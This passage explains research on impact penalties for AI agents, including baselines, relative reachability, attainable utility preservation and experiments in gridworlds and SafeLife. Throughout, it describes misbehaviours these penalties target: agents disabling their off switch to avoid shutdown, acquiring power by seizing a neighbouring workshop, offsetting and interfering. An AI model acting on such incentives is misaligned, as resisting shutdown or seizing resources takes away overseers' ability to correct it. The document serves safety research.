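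They also propose measuring impact by detectability. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. An ideal reasoner could examine a random sample of data about the world, say fifty years from now, and enlarge the sample until the evidence favoured X or ¬X by more than ten to one. A small sample would be enough to detect an agent that had rearranged the world. The lower the impact, the larger the sample needed, so the penalty has to fall as the required sample grows.

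The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers use to compare language models, doesn't work here because it becomes infinite when something certain in one future is impossible in the other. In this case, the agent staying off is certain given ¬X and impossible given X. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest related measures that stay finite, but they don't test any of their proposals experimentally.

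### The dial

Armstrong and Levinstein compare choosing μ to tuning a dial. The owner could start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This would be easy with the figures in the table, because the agent uses the usual wire at every value of μ between 10 and 0.8.

But any visible action by a powerful AI might have a large impact. People might report it and discuss it, and it could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Suppose this adds 100 points to every plan except doing nothing:

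| Plan | Impact | Score at μ = 0.13 | Score at μ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual wire | 101 | −3.13 | −2.63 |
| District's wire | 105 | −0.45 | 0.08 |
| District's wire and river cooling | 120 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When μ falls below about 0.128, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to draining the river. It doesn't choose either of the other plans at any value of μ, because once it has to accept the extra 100 points, it does better by making a lot of paperclips.

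The upper limit on u solves the problem in this example. If u stops rising at 10 million paperclips, the river plan offers no advantage, and the agent switches to the usual wire when μ falls below about 0.1. The limit wouldn't help if the owner set it at 15 million, which the works can reach only by using the river.

Even if a safe range of μ exists, the owner may miss it. If she lowers μ by 0.05 at a time, she can easily skip a range only 0.01 wide. Lindner and colleagues add that other common ways of tuning μ have the same weakness.

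In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind called this tuning procedure ad hoc. A range of weights had worked in her experiments in a small simulated world, but she didn't know whether the same would be true in more complex environments, and suggested tuning the weight in a realistic simulation first. Her team had tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best results on a performance score that the agent couldn't see. The owner of the works has no such score, and if she had one, she could use it as the agent's objective.

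More recent work on training agents faces the same trade-off. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which a penalty without any reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent operates, and claims formal guarantees on how often the agent commits violations, though the value of these guarantees depends on how well violations are defined.

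### Letting wanted effects through

Instead of lowering μ, the designers can exempt the effects they want. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is easier than listing harms, because people usually know much more about what they want from an agent than about everything that could go wrong.

Their simplest method is to exempt the agent's output from the penalty. Suppose the agent at the works only sends the owner a production schedule. If the agent is off, another device sends her a random schedule, so any schedule could in principle appear without the agent. The agent compares the futures with and without it, assuming that she receives the same schedule in both. It therefore has no reason to reduce the schedule's effects, but anything else it does, such as copying itself onto another computer, still counts as impact. The schedule can still be dangerous, because the agent incurs no penalty if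 the schedule includes an instruction to pump water from the river and she follows it.

The designers could exempt a result instead of a message. In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the agent recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the agent is off, a stock is picked at random instead. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The agent has to make the world in which its advice succeeded resemble the world in which a random choice happened to succeed. A random choice succeeds one time in a thousand, so the second world isn't especially strange. The agent makes a good outcome more likely, but that outcome could have happened without it.

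A task such as deflecting an asteroid can't have a low impact if it succeeds. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, aiming a laser at the asteroid. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each cares only about what happens if the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser misses whatever Alice does, so she can give the correct coordinate and still have a low impact. The same is true of Bob. But both are almost certain to be on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

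If Alice tried to escape, or hid something dangerous in her coordinate, this would have an impact even with Bob off, so the penalty would discourage it. The penalty wouldn't discourage harm that happens only when both agents are on, though neither agent has a reason to seek such harm. The method also requires that the agents can't observe each other. If Alice were a robot that could see Bob working, she would have to keep acting as if he were off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become undefined.

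### Interference

Later researchers chose baselines that they could compute in small simulations. In these simulations, time passes in steps, and the agent can choose a "no-op", which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. The researchers compared three baselines: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would exist if it had done nothing in the last step only.

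A vase on a conveyor belt shows the differences. Suppose a potter has put a flawed vase on the belt so that it will fall off the end and break, and the agent only has to cross the room. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the vase is whole, the agent incurs a penalty when the vase breaks. It can avoid the penalty by taking the vase off the belt. This is interference, in which the agent blocks a change that it didn't cause. At the works, the same baseline would give the agent a reason to dam the river upstream if the water level normally dropped every summer.

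Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference with a dish of sushi on a belt that led to a hungry customer. Taking the sushi did not change the number of steps the agent needed to reach its goal. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. With the starting state as the baseline, penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility (deviation measures explained in the next section) lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the customer's sushi. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close to 1, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

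*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a formal test. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the impact term. An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy, so if it can score higher by doing so, the impact term gives it an incentive to interfere.

### Offsetting and delayed effects

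Now suppose someone wants the vase, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the vase would have broken. So an undamaged vase counts as impact when the baseline is inaction from the start.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step in which the vase is whole but would otherwise have been broken. If the agent saves the vase with 17 steps left and then stops, it ends with 50 − 17 = 33 points. If it then puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, it ends with 50 − 3 = 47 points. An agent offsets when it undoes its own results to return to the baseline. A paperclip-making agent might offset by delivering the paperclips, collecting its score and then melting them down.

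In Krakovna and colleagues' vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. When the penalty compared the world with one where the agent had done nothing from the start, several versions reduced the score to 0 because the agent put the vase back on the belt. Some versions that penalised only irreversible changes avoided this. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset by putting it back.

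Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing in the last step removes the incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays whole if the agent does nothing, so breaking it would now depart from the baseline. Every penalty with this stepwise baseline passed the test.

It misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase too. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it skipped that action as well. The vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent incurs a penalty for dropping it.

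Rollouts don't give the agent a reason to undo a harmful effect it has already set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to leave the house to go to the shop. When it opens the door, a rollout shows that the wind will knock over a vase, and the agent incurs the penalty, which it accepts because it has to open the door to do its task. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase stays whole in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door, and this offsetting is desirable.

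*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more dangerous case. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing keeps the car moving at a constant speed, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to brake when a pedestrian appears at a red light.

| Baseline | Reason to block changes it didn't cause | Reason to undo its own good result | Reason to undo harm it has set in motion |
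|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | If the result differs from the starting state | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction in the last step, with rollouts | No | No | No |

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said these cases had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, which she had favoured in the paper with the vase test. She now preferred a baseline closer to inaction from the start, with a better task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent earned a reward for every step the vase was intact, it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

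Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this fix. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects in the states it is rewarded for. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

In a comment on her post, Vika Krakovna mentions an alternative for tasks with occasional rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline from the state in which the agent last earned a reward. Once the agent earns its reward for saving the vase, the baseline would contain an intact vase. Until then, the agent would still have a reason to undo any harm it had set in motion. Krakovna considers this kind of reset ad hoc and thinks there might be no elegant answer.

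### What counts as doing nothing

A no-op is easy to define in a simulation, but it may be dangerous in practice. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing will soon cause a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2019, the stepwise baseline then gives the agent no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it works only for driving.

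Rollouts have a similar problem. Suppose an agent jumps, and the rollout predicts what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. In that prediction the agent never prepares to land, so it is penalised for a fall even if it would have landed safely. Lindner and colleagues, who give this example, suggest using the agent's actual policy for the prediction instead of inaction.

The baseline can be a car that crashes, because it only shows what would happen by default. Comparing the agent with it avoids penalising the agent for other people's actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that researchers on side effects use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance. If someone would drown in the river with the agent off, the drowning isn't part of the agent's impact. The drawback is that the penalty gives the agent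 no reason to prevent it.

A baseline of inaction from the start also becomes less relevant over time. After ten years, the agent at the factory would compare the district with one where the factory had stood idle the whole time.

For agents that act through software, people can agree on the baseline beforehand. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices an agent's effects on things like financial ledgers, databases and security permissions, relative to a default action set by contract. The operator can't change the default after seeing the price, so they can't pick a baseline that makes the agent look harmless.

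### Weather and chance

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference soon leads to very different outcomes. An agent changes where and when storms occur months later just by moving about. If the penalty counts all such changes, every action has a large impact, and the dial may have no safe range. The agent may also lose its reason to avoid deliberately causing a hurricane, since it will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem grows as the agent gets better at prediction, because with a better model of the weather it foresees more of these effects.

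Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities would help, because an agent that merely moves about doesn't noticeably change the chance of a hurricane on a given day, but one that deliberately causes a hurricane does. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered this idea promising but knew of no working method based on it.

But averaging over possible futures makes interference harder to detect. Suppose a customer comes in and eats the sushi on 10% of days. The agent should let her eat on those days and leave the sushi alone on the others. If it instead saved the sushi whenever she came, and destroyed it on one in nine of the other days, the overall chance of the sushi disappearing would still be 10%. Adding a variable for whether the customer has eaten would reveal this particular interference. Krakovna said in the interview that the outcome should be compared with what would have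 happened on that specific day. Researchers can do this in a simulation by replaying the same random numbers, but she didn't know how to do it in the real world.

She was also unsure whether a penalty should count butterfly effects. Ignoring them would let the agent use them to achieve large effects without a penalty, for example by choosing a voter's breakfast to decide an election, but counting them creates other strange incentives.

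### Can a penalty recognise the consequences people want?

An impact penalty may treat the consequences of completing a task as side effects. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent that has to cure cancer with minimal impact might kill enough people to bring the death rate back up to the baseline. In another, an agent that has to paint every car pink might try to stop people noticing the new colour, because their surprise is also a change.

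The designer could exempt from the penalty everything that follows once the task is complete. The agent would then not be penalised when patients live longer or drivers are surprised. But if the agent used paint made of microscopic machines that copy themselves, the exemption would also cover any copying that continued after the last car was pink.

A narrower rule would exempt only consequences shared by most ways of doing the task. Almost any method of painting cars pink leads people to notice the colour, but very few methods release self-copying machines, so the rule would exempt the first consequence and not the second, without mentioning what people value. The rule works less well for shutting down a nuclear power station. If the usual methods released some radioactivity, the rule would exempt a typical release, although we would want the agent to prevent as much of it as it could.

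Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent may not interfere with anything the completed task causes, but it may undo the other effects of its actions. In a detailed enough graph, the drivers' surprise comes from the cars being pink, while the copying comes from the agent's choice of paint, so the agent could leave the drivers alone and stop the machines. The method requires such a graph and a task with a definite goal state. It also prevents the agent from undoing unwelcome consequences of success. If a cancer cure caused hospitals to lose income, the agent couldn't help them. Whether it should help them depends on what people value.

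Some side effects differ only in how much people mind them. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two processes make the same amount of the chemical, but one releases 10 kg of toxic waste and the other releases 100 kg of oxygen. At any penalty weight above zero, the agent prefers the toxic process, and at a high enough weight it stops production altogether. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

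*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the general form of the penalty but subtracts harm relative to a reference action instead of all change. This would handle the chemical plant if the designer could specify what counts as harm, but the original reason for penalising all change was to avoid having to specify that.

Krakovna told AXRP that she doubted anyone could build a useful impact measure that contained no information about human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. One of her examples, from Armstrong, is an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People don't mind if the water is ordinary, but they may if it is special in some way. She thought a measure could be worth having even if it wasn't free of values. Designers could build human preferences into the features it uses to describe the world, or give more weight to the options people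 care about. She was less certain that this would be easier than teaching the agent human values directly, though she thought a separate term for impact might make the agent's reward easier to understand.

Designers could also use the penalty to decide when the agent has to ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high value as a sign that the designer should give feedback. The agent at the works would list the largest effects of its plan, and the owner would see the river near the top before any pumps ran. The measure wouldn't have to separate good effects from bad ones, as long as it rated every serious harm as large. But the list would have to be short enough for her to read, because she would probably never get to the river if it came after a thousand harmless changes in the weather.

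## Ways of measuring how much an agent has changed

So far the owner of the works has had a ready-made number for each plan's impact. To calculate the numbers herself, she has to choose a deviation measure.

A designer might measure an agent's impact by counting everything that has moved. Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an argument against this in *Low-impact agency*. An agent might work out that its actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would then add very little to the total mass displaced.

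A count also gives the same result for a crate moved to the middle of the floor and a crate jammed into a corner, although only the first can still be moved. The best-known measures are therefore based on how an agent's actions change what it could do next.

### Getting back to the baseline

The plainest of these measures is unreachability, which is how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline. In their 2019 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

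R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, a state 100 steps away has 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The unreachability of the baseline is 1 − R(current state; baseline). If γ is exactly 1, time doesn't matter, and the measure penalises only what the agent can't undo.

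Unreachability doesn't measure the size of the damage. Any irreversible act raises it to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases counts the same as breaking one. At the works, melting down the shelving would count the same as cutting the first piece of wire.

Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulated world where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. Even then it can't restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes had an unreachability of 1, so the agent took the shorter one. On the scale used in the sushi test, it scored 0 with every baseline, no better than an agent without a penalty.

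### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, considers every state the agent might want to get to, not only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0)

Each of the |S| possible states adds to the sum the reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline, or zero if the state has become easier to reach. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route and scored close to 1, whichever baseline the researchers used.

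The measure grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, and γ is 1. The vases have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and while they are all whole the agent can bring about any of them. Breaking one vase rules out half of the arrangements, which adds 0.5 to the measure. Breaking a second rules out another quarter and adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to be careful with the rest.

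Krakovna and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to states people value could correct this. The weights would be learned from human feedback, so the designer would again need information about human values. They also point out that the measure counts the time it takes to reach a state but not other drawbacks of getting there. If the agent could restore the river in one step, but only by flooding the district, the river would still count as easy to restore.

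Relative reachability compares an agent's options one at a time, so gaining one option can't cancel the loss of another. Measuring the total would be simpler, but it would miss some damage. Empowerment, an older measure, is roughly how much control an agent has over what happens next. If an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, its empowerment may stay the same, because it has lost some options and gained others.

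Comparing the reachability of states takes a great deal of computing, because the agent has to estimate how reachable every state is from every other. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't practical beyond small grids, and suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals where relative reachability uses states. The designer gives the agent its task and also a set of N auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then worked only towards that goal. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises the average difference between acting and doing nothing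 (∅):

penalty(s, a) = (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty.

The designer may have specified the task wrongly, and she can't include the right objective among the auxiliary goals because she doesn't know how to write it down. Turner and colleagues argue that she may not need to. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that requires its products. If an agent stays able to achieve many unrelated goals, it can probably still achieve the right one, so she can later correct its instructions and have it achieve that objective.

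Suppose the owner of the works chooses two auxiliary goals, storing wire and packing orders, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Plan A makes one clip and slightly reduces the storage space. Plan B makes three clips by melting the shelving. (The figures are invented, and each plan counts as a single action.)

| Plan | Clips | Storing wire | Packing orders | Mean change | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 3 |
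|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2.3 | −0.5 | −18 |

Plan A beats plan B when 1 − 0.5λ is greater than 3 − 7λ, which is true when λ is above about 0.31. Plan A beats doing nothing when λ is below 2. So the agent melts the shelving when the weight λ is below about 0.31, makes one clip when it is between 0.31 and 2, and does nothing when it is above 2.

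The useful range exists because plan A does less damage per clip than plan B. If plan A's mean change were greater than about 2.33, plan B's change per clip, the agent would switch straight from doing nothing to melting the shelving as the owner lowered the weight.

The 2019 version of AUP also divides the total change by the total value of the auxiliary goals under inaction, here 20. Plan A's penalty is then 0.05 and plan B's is 0.7, so the owner would have to multiply her weights by ten to get the same choices. The division lets her rescale the auxiliary rewards without finding a new weight.

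AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can get with certainty from either of two states to the other within k steps, then the attainable value of any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that can undo an action in five steps has changed each value by at most about 4.9, out of a maximum of 100.

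The measure misses changes that don't affect the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. If neither storing wire nor packing orders needs the river, the agent can drain it without penalty. In the same paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, ignores any state that becomes easier to reach. AUP penalises a rise in attainable value as much as a fall. (A designer can combine either rule with either measure.)

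Suppose the agent has a third option, plan C, in which it takes over the workshop next door, makes three clips, and can then earn 16 from storing wire and 18 from packing orders. If the penalty counts only losses, it is zero, and the agent chooses plan C at every weight λ above zero. If the penalty also counts gains, the mean change is 7, the same as for melting the shelving, and the agent prefers plan A once λ is above 0.31.

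This rule discourages an agent from acquiring power. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that takes more of them raises its attainable value for most of the auxiliary goals at once and receives a large penalty. Naiff and Goel note that this gives the agent a reason not to amass power or improve itself. Turner later collected the research in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). However, the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. The next section considers whether the agent could evade it by building helpers.

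Counting gains also discourages the agent from resisting being switched off. If people are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, while disabling the off switch would preserve all those abilities. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage disabling the switch, because no goal becomes harder to achieve than if the agent had done nothing. AUP also penalises gains, so it treats disabling the switch as a huge change. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because people can correct an agent's objective only if the agent allows it.

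Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an agent that could disable an off switch before the switch ended the trial. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when they counted all changes. This didn't carry over to another small world, where interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the trial. The result therefore depends partly on how a simulation represents switching off.

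The drawback of penalising all differences is that improvements count as impact. An agent that mends a broken machine incurs a penalty for making many goals easier to achieve. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this approach can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

### Keeping future tasks possible

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people will want other things done in the same place afterwards. In their model, the agent's current task comes first and an unknown second task follows, starting from whatever state the agent has left behind. The agent earns an extra reward for being well placed to do the second task:

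extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i consists of reaching one particular state, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues made every future task equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is again the number of steps needed to complete the task. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. β sets how much weight future tasks get, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task.

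By itself, this reward makes the agent interfere. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent takes it before the customer can eat it. To prevent this, the designer adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

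Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs five steps to reach a goal, so that reaching it is worth 0.59. If the real agent needs ten steps, it gets 0.35, and the shortfall of 0.24 is exactly the loss that relative reachability would count. If the real agent needs only two steps, it still gets 0.59, because it has to wait for the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in worlds without chance the two methods give an agent the same incentives, provided they use the same baseline. The future-task method therefore gives relative reachability a clearer justification but, like relative reachability, it ignores gains.

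They compared the method with no extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. In the two largest worlds, the agent had to collect coins that disappeared when it took them, and boxes stood in the way. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects in each trial:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
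| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start failed whenever the task was irreversible, because the agent lost that reward whatever it did and so had no reason to be careful. The future-tasks method with a baseline worked perfectly when the computer could calculate the values exactly, but exact calculation was impossible with three boxes. The neural network could handle the three-box world, but its agent still spoiled about one box in three.

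### AUP in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five grids, each with a different mistake the agent could make. The mistakes were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt to break, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. For each auxiliary goal, the researchers gave every state a random reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none of the goals described a crate or a person.

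Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Two others, including one without a penalty, learned by trial and error.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
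| AUP, compared with inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, learning by trial and error | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP passed two more of the five tests than relative reachability, but the version of relative reachability tested counted only losses and used inaction from the start as its baseline. When the researchers gave AUP those settings, it failed the same two tests, one for each setting. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's settings. The table is therefore good evidence about baselines and counting gains, but weak evidence that measuring an agent's ability to achieve goals works better than measuring its ability to reach states.

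The trial-and-error agent failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with a single step of doing nothing. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With the test's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the calculation assumes the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal, which it does best by disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, only 1 point. An agent that can predict the results of continued inaction compares 250 points with the value of being switched off, so it incurs the full penalty.

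Five random goals were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. If attainable values for different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that protected the crate. The result suggests that the same few actions lower the attainable value of most goals, at least in worlds as small as these.

The tests also showed that the agent never finished the task when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the trial and brought every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty divided by the total was exactly 1. The task reward was also 1, so finishing earned the agent 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

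### AUP in a larger world

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that research on side effects had mostly used simple grids. Wainwright and Eckersley had built a harder test, SafeLife, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could be applied to large, changing worlds.

SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many living neighbours it has. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

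When Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife in 2020, there were billions of states, too many to assign each a random reward. They instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images, to reduce the agent's view to a single number. Raising that number was the only auxiliary goal. Another network trained for a million steps to predict how well the agent could raise it. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps with the penalty, whose weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

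They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
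| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because little changed there unless the agent changed it. Counting altered cells in those tasks was therefore almost the same as measuring the side-effect score directly. AUP's advantage was clearest in the last task, where cells also appeared by themselves and an agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and achieved nothing.

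Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce success at the task. Turner and colleagues think this may be true of an agent that behaves perfectly, but not of one that is still learning. In two of the tasks, AUP earned more reward than the agent without a penalty, and it also learned faster once the penalty began. They suggest the penalty may have guided the agent's learning, but they didn't establish why AUP did better.

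In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight did worse, whereas in the small grids more goals had meant fewer side effects. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who left it as an open question. They also tried a goal that was a random combination of image values, without the autoencoder. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others.

The agent's behaviour again depended heavily on the penalty's weight, λ. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving altogether. The main comparison tested each agent in the same eight worlds it had trained on. In one of the tasks, side effects tended to increase as the number of training worlds grew, up to a new world for every trial, although every version of AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

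### A goal revealed later

These experiments left open what problem the penalties were solving. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) proposed that the problem is how an assistant should behave before it learns the true goal. At first the assistant knows only how likely each possible goal is. At some point a person who knows the true goal reveals it, and from then on the assistant pursues it as well as it can.

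If the person has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step, the best policy is the one that maximises the total of

(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average attainable value from s

where the averages cover all the possible goals. Future steps count for less, by a factor of (1 − p)γ each. The first term covers the possibility that the assistant has to carry on without knowing the goal, and the second covers the possibility that it is about to find out. If the person will probably take a very long time, the assistant can do no better than maximise the average reward.

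An equivalent formula resembles an impact penalty. The assistant maximises the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the attainable value it has lost compared with a baseline. The penalty weight, p/(1 − p), can be interpreted as the odds that the person will reveal the goal at the next step.

In the shelving example, suppose each plan leads to a state where the agent stays until the owner tells it what she really wants, and that the number of clips is the average reward per step. The agent chose plan A for weights between 0.31 and 2, which correspond to a probability p between about 24% and 67% that the owner speaks up at each step. Below that range, the agent melts the shelving because it expects to benefit from the extra clips for longer, and above it, the agent does nothing and keeps all its options.

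AUP penalises gains in attainable value, but the theory's formula rewards them, since an assistant with more resources can do more for whichever goal the person reveals. An assistant following the formula would therefore take over the workshop next door at any weight. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective. This danger is the main reason for penalising gains, but their model leaves it out, because in the model the person reveals the goal at a time that doesn't depend on what the assistant does. They acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution, and they call the choice of baseline and of how to count changes "more of an art than a science".

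They tested whether AUP would nevertheless do well by the theory's standard. In the worlds with the crate and the person, an agent followed its policy for ten steps, then learned the true goal and pursued it perfectly. The researchers compared an AUP agent with an agent without a penalty on 1,000 random goals:

| World | AUP did better | Average advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 78% of goals | 15.59 | 10.27 |
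| Person | 49% of goals | 1.22 | −0.03 |

In the world with the person, AUP had almost no advantage on a typical goal, and the researchers weren't sure why the two worlds differed. They also tested the goal people would want, reaching the target without the side effect. AUP's advantage on that goal was 472 in the crate world and 495 in the world with the person. On the opposite goal, AUP did worse by only 2 and 20 respectively, because the agent could still do the damage later, and keeping that option was worth almost as much as having already done it.

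These results support AUP as a way of keeping an agent correctable when some goals matter far more than others, as they do to people. The theory assumes that the distribution of possible goals is known, and the results don't provide it. Turner and colleagues suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well without an accurate distribution, but leave this to future research.

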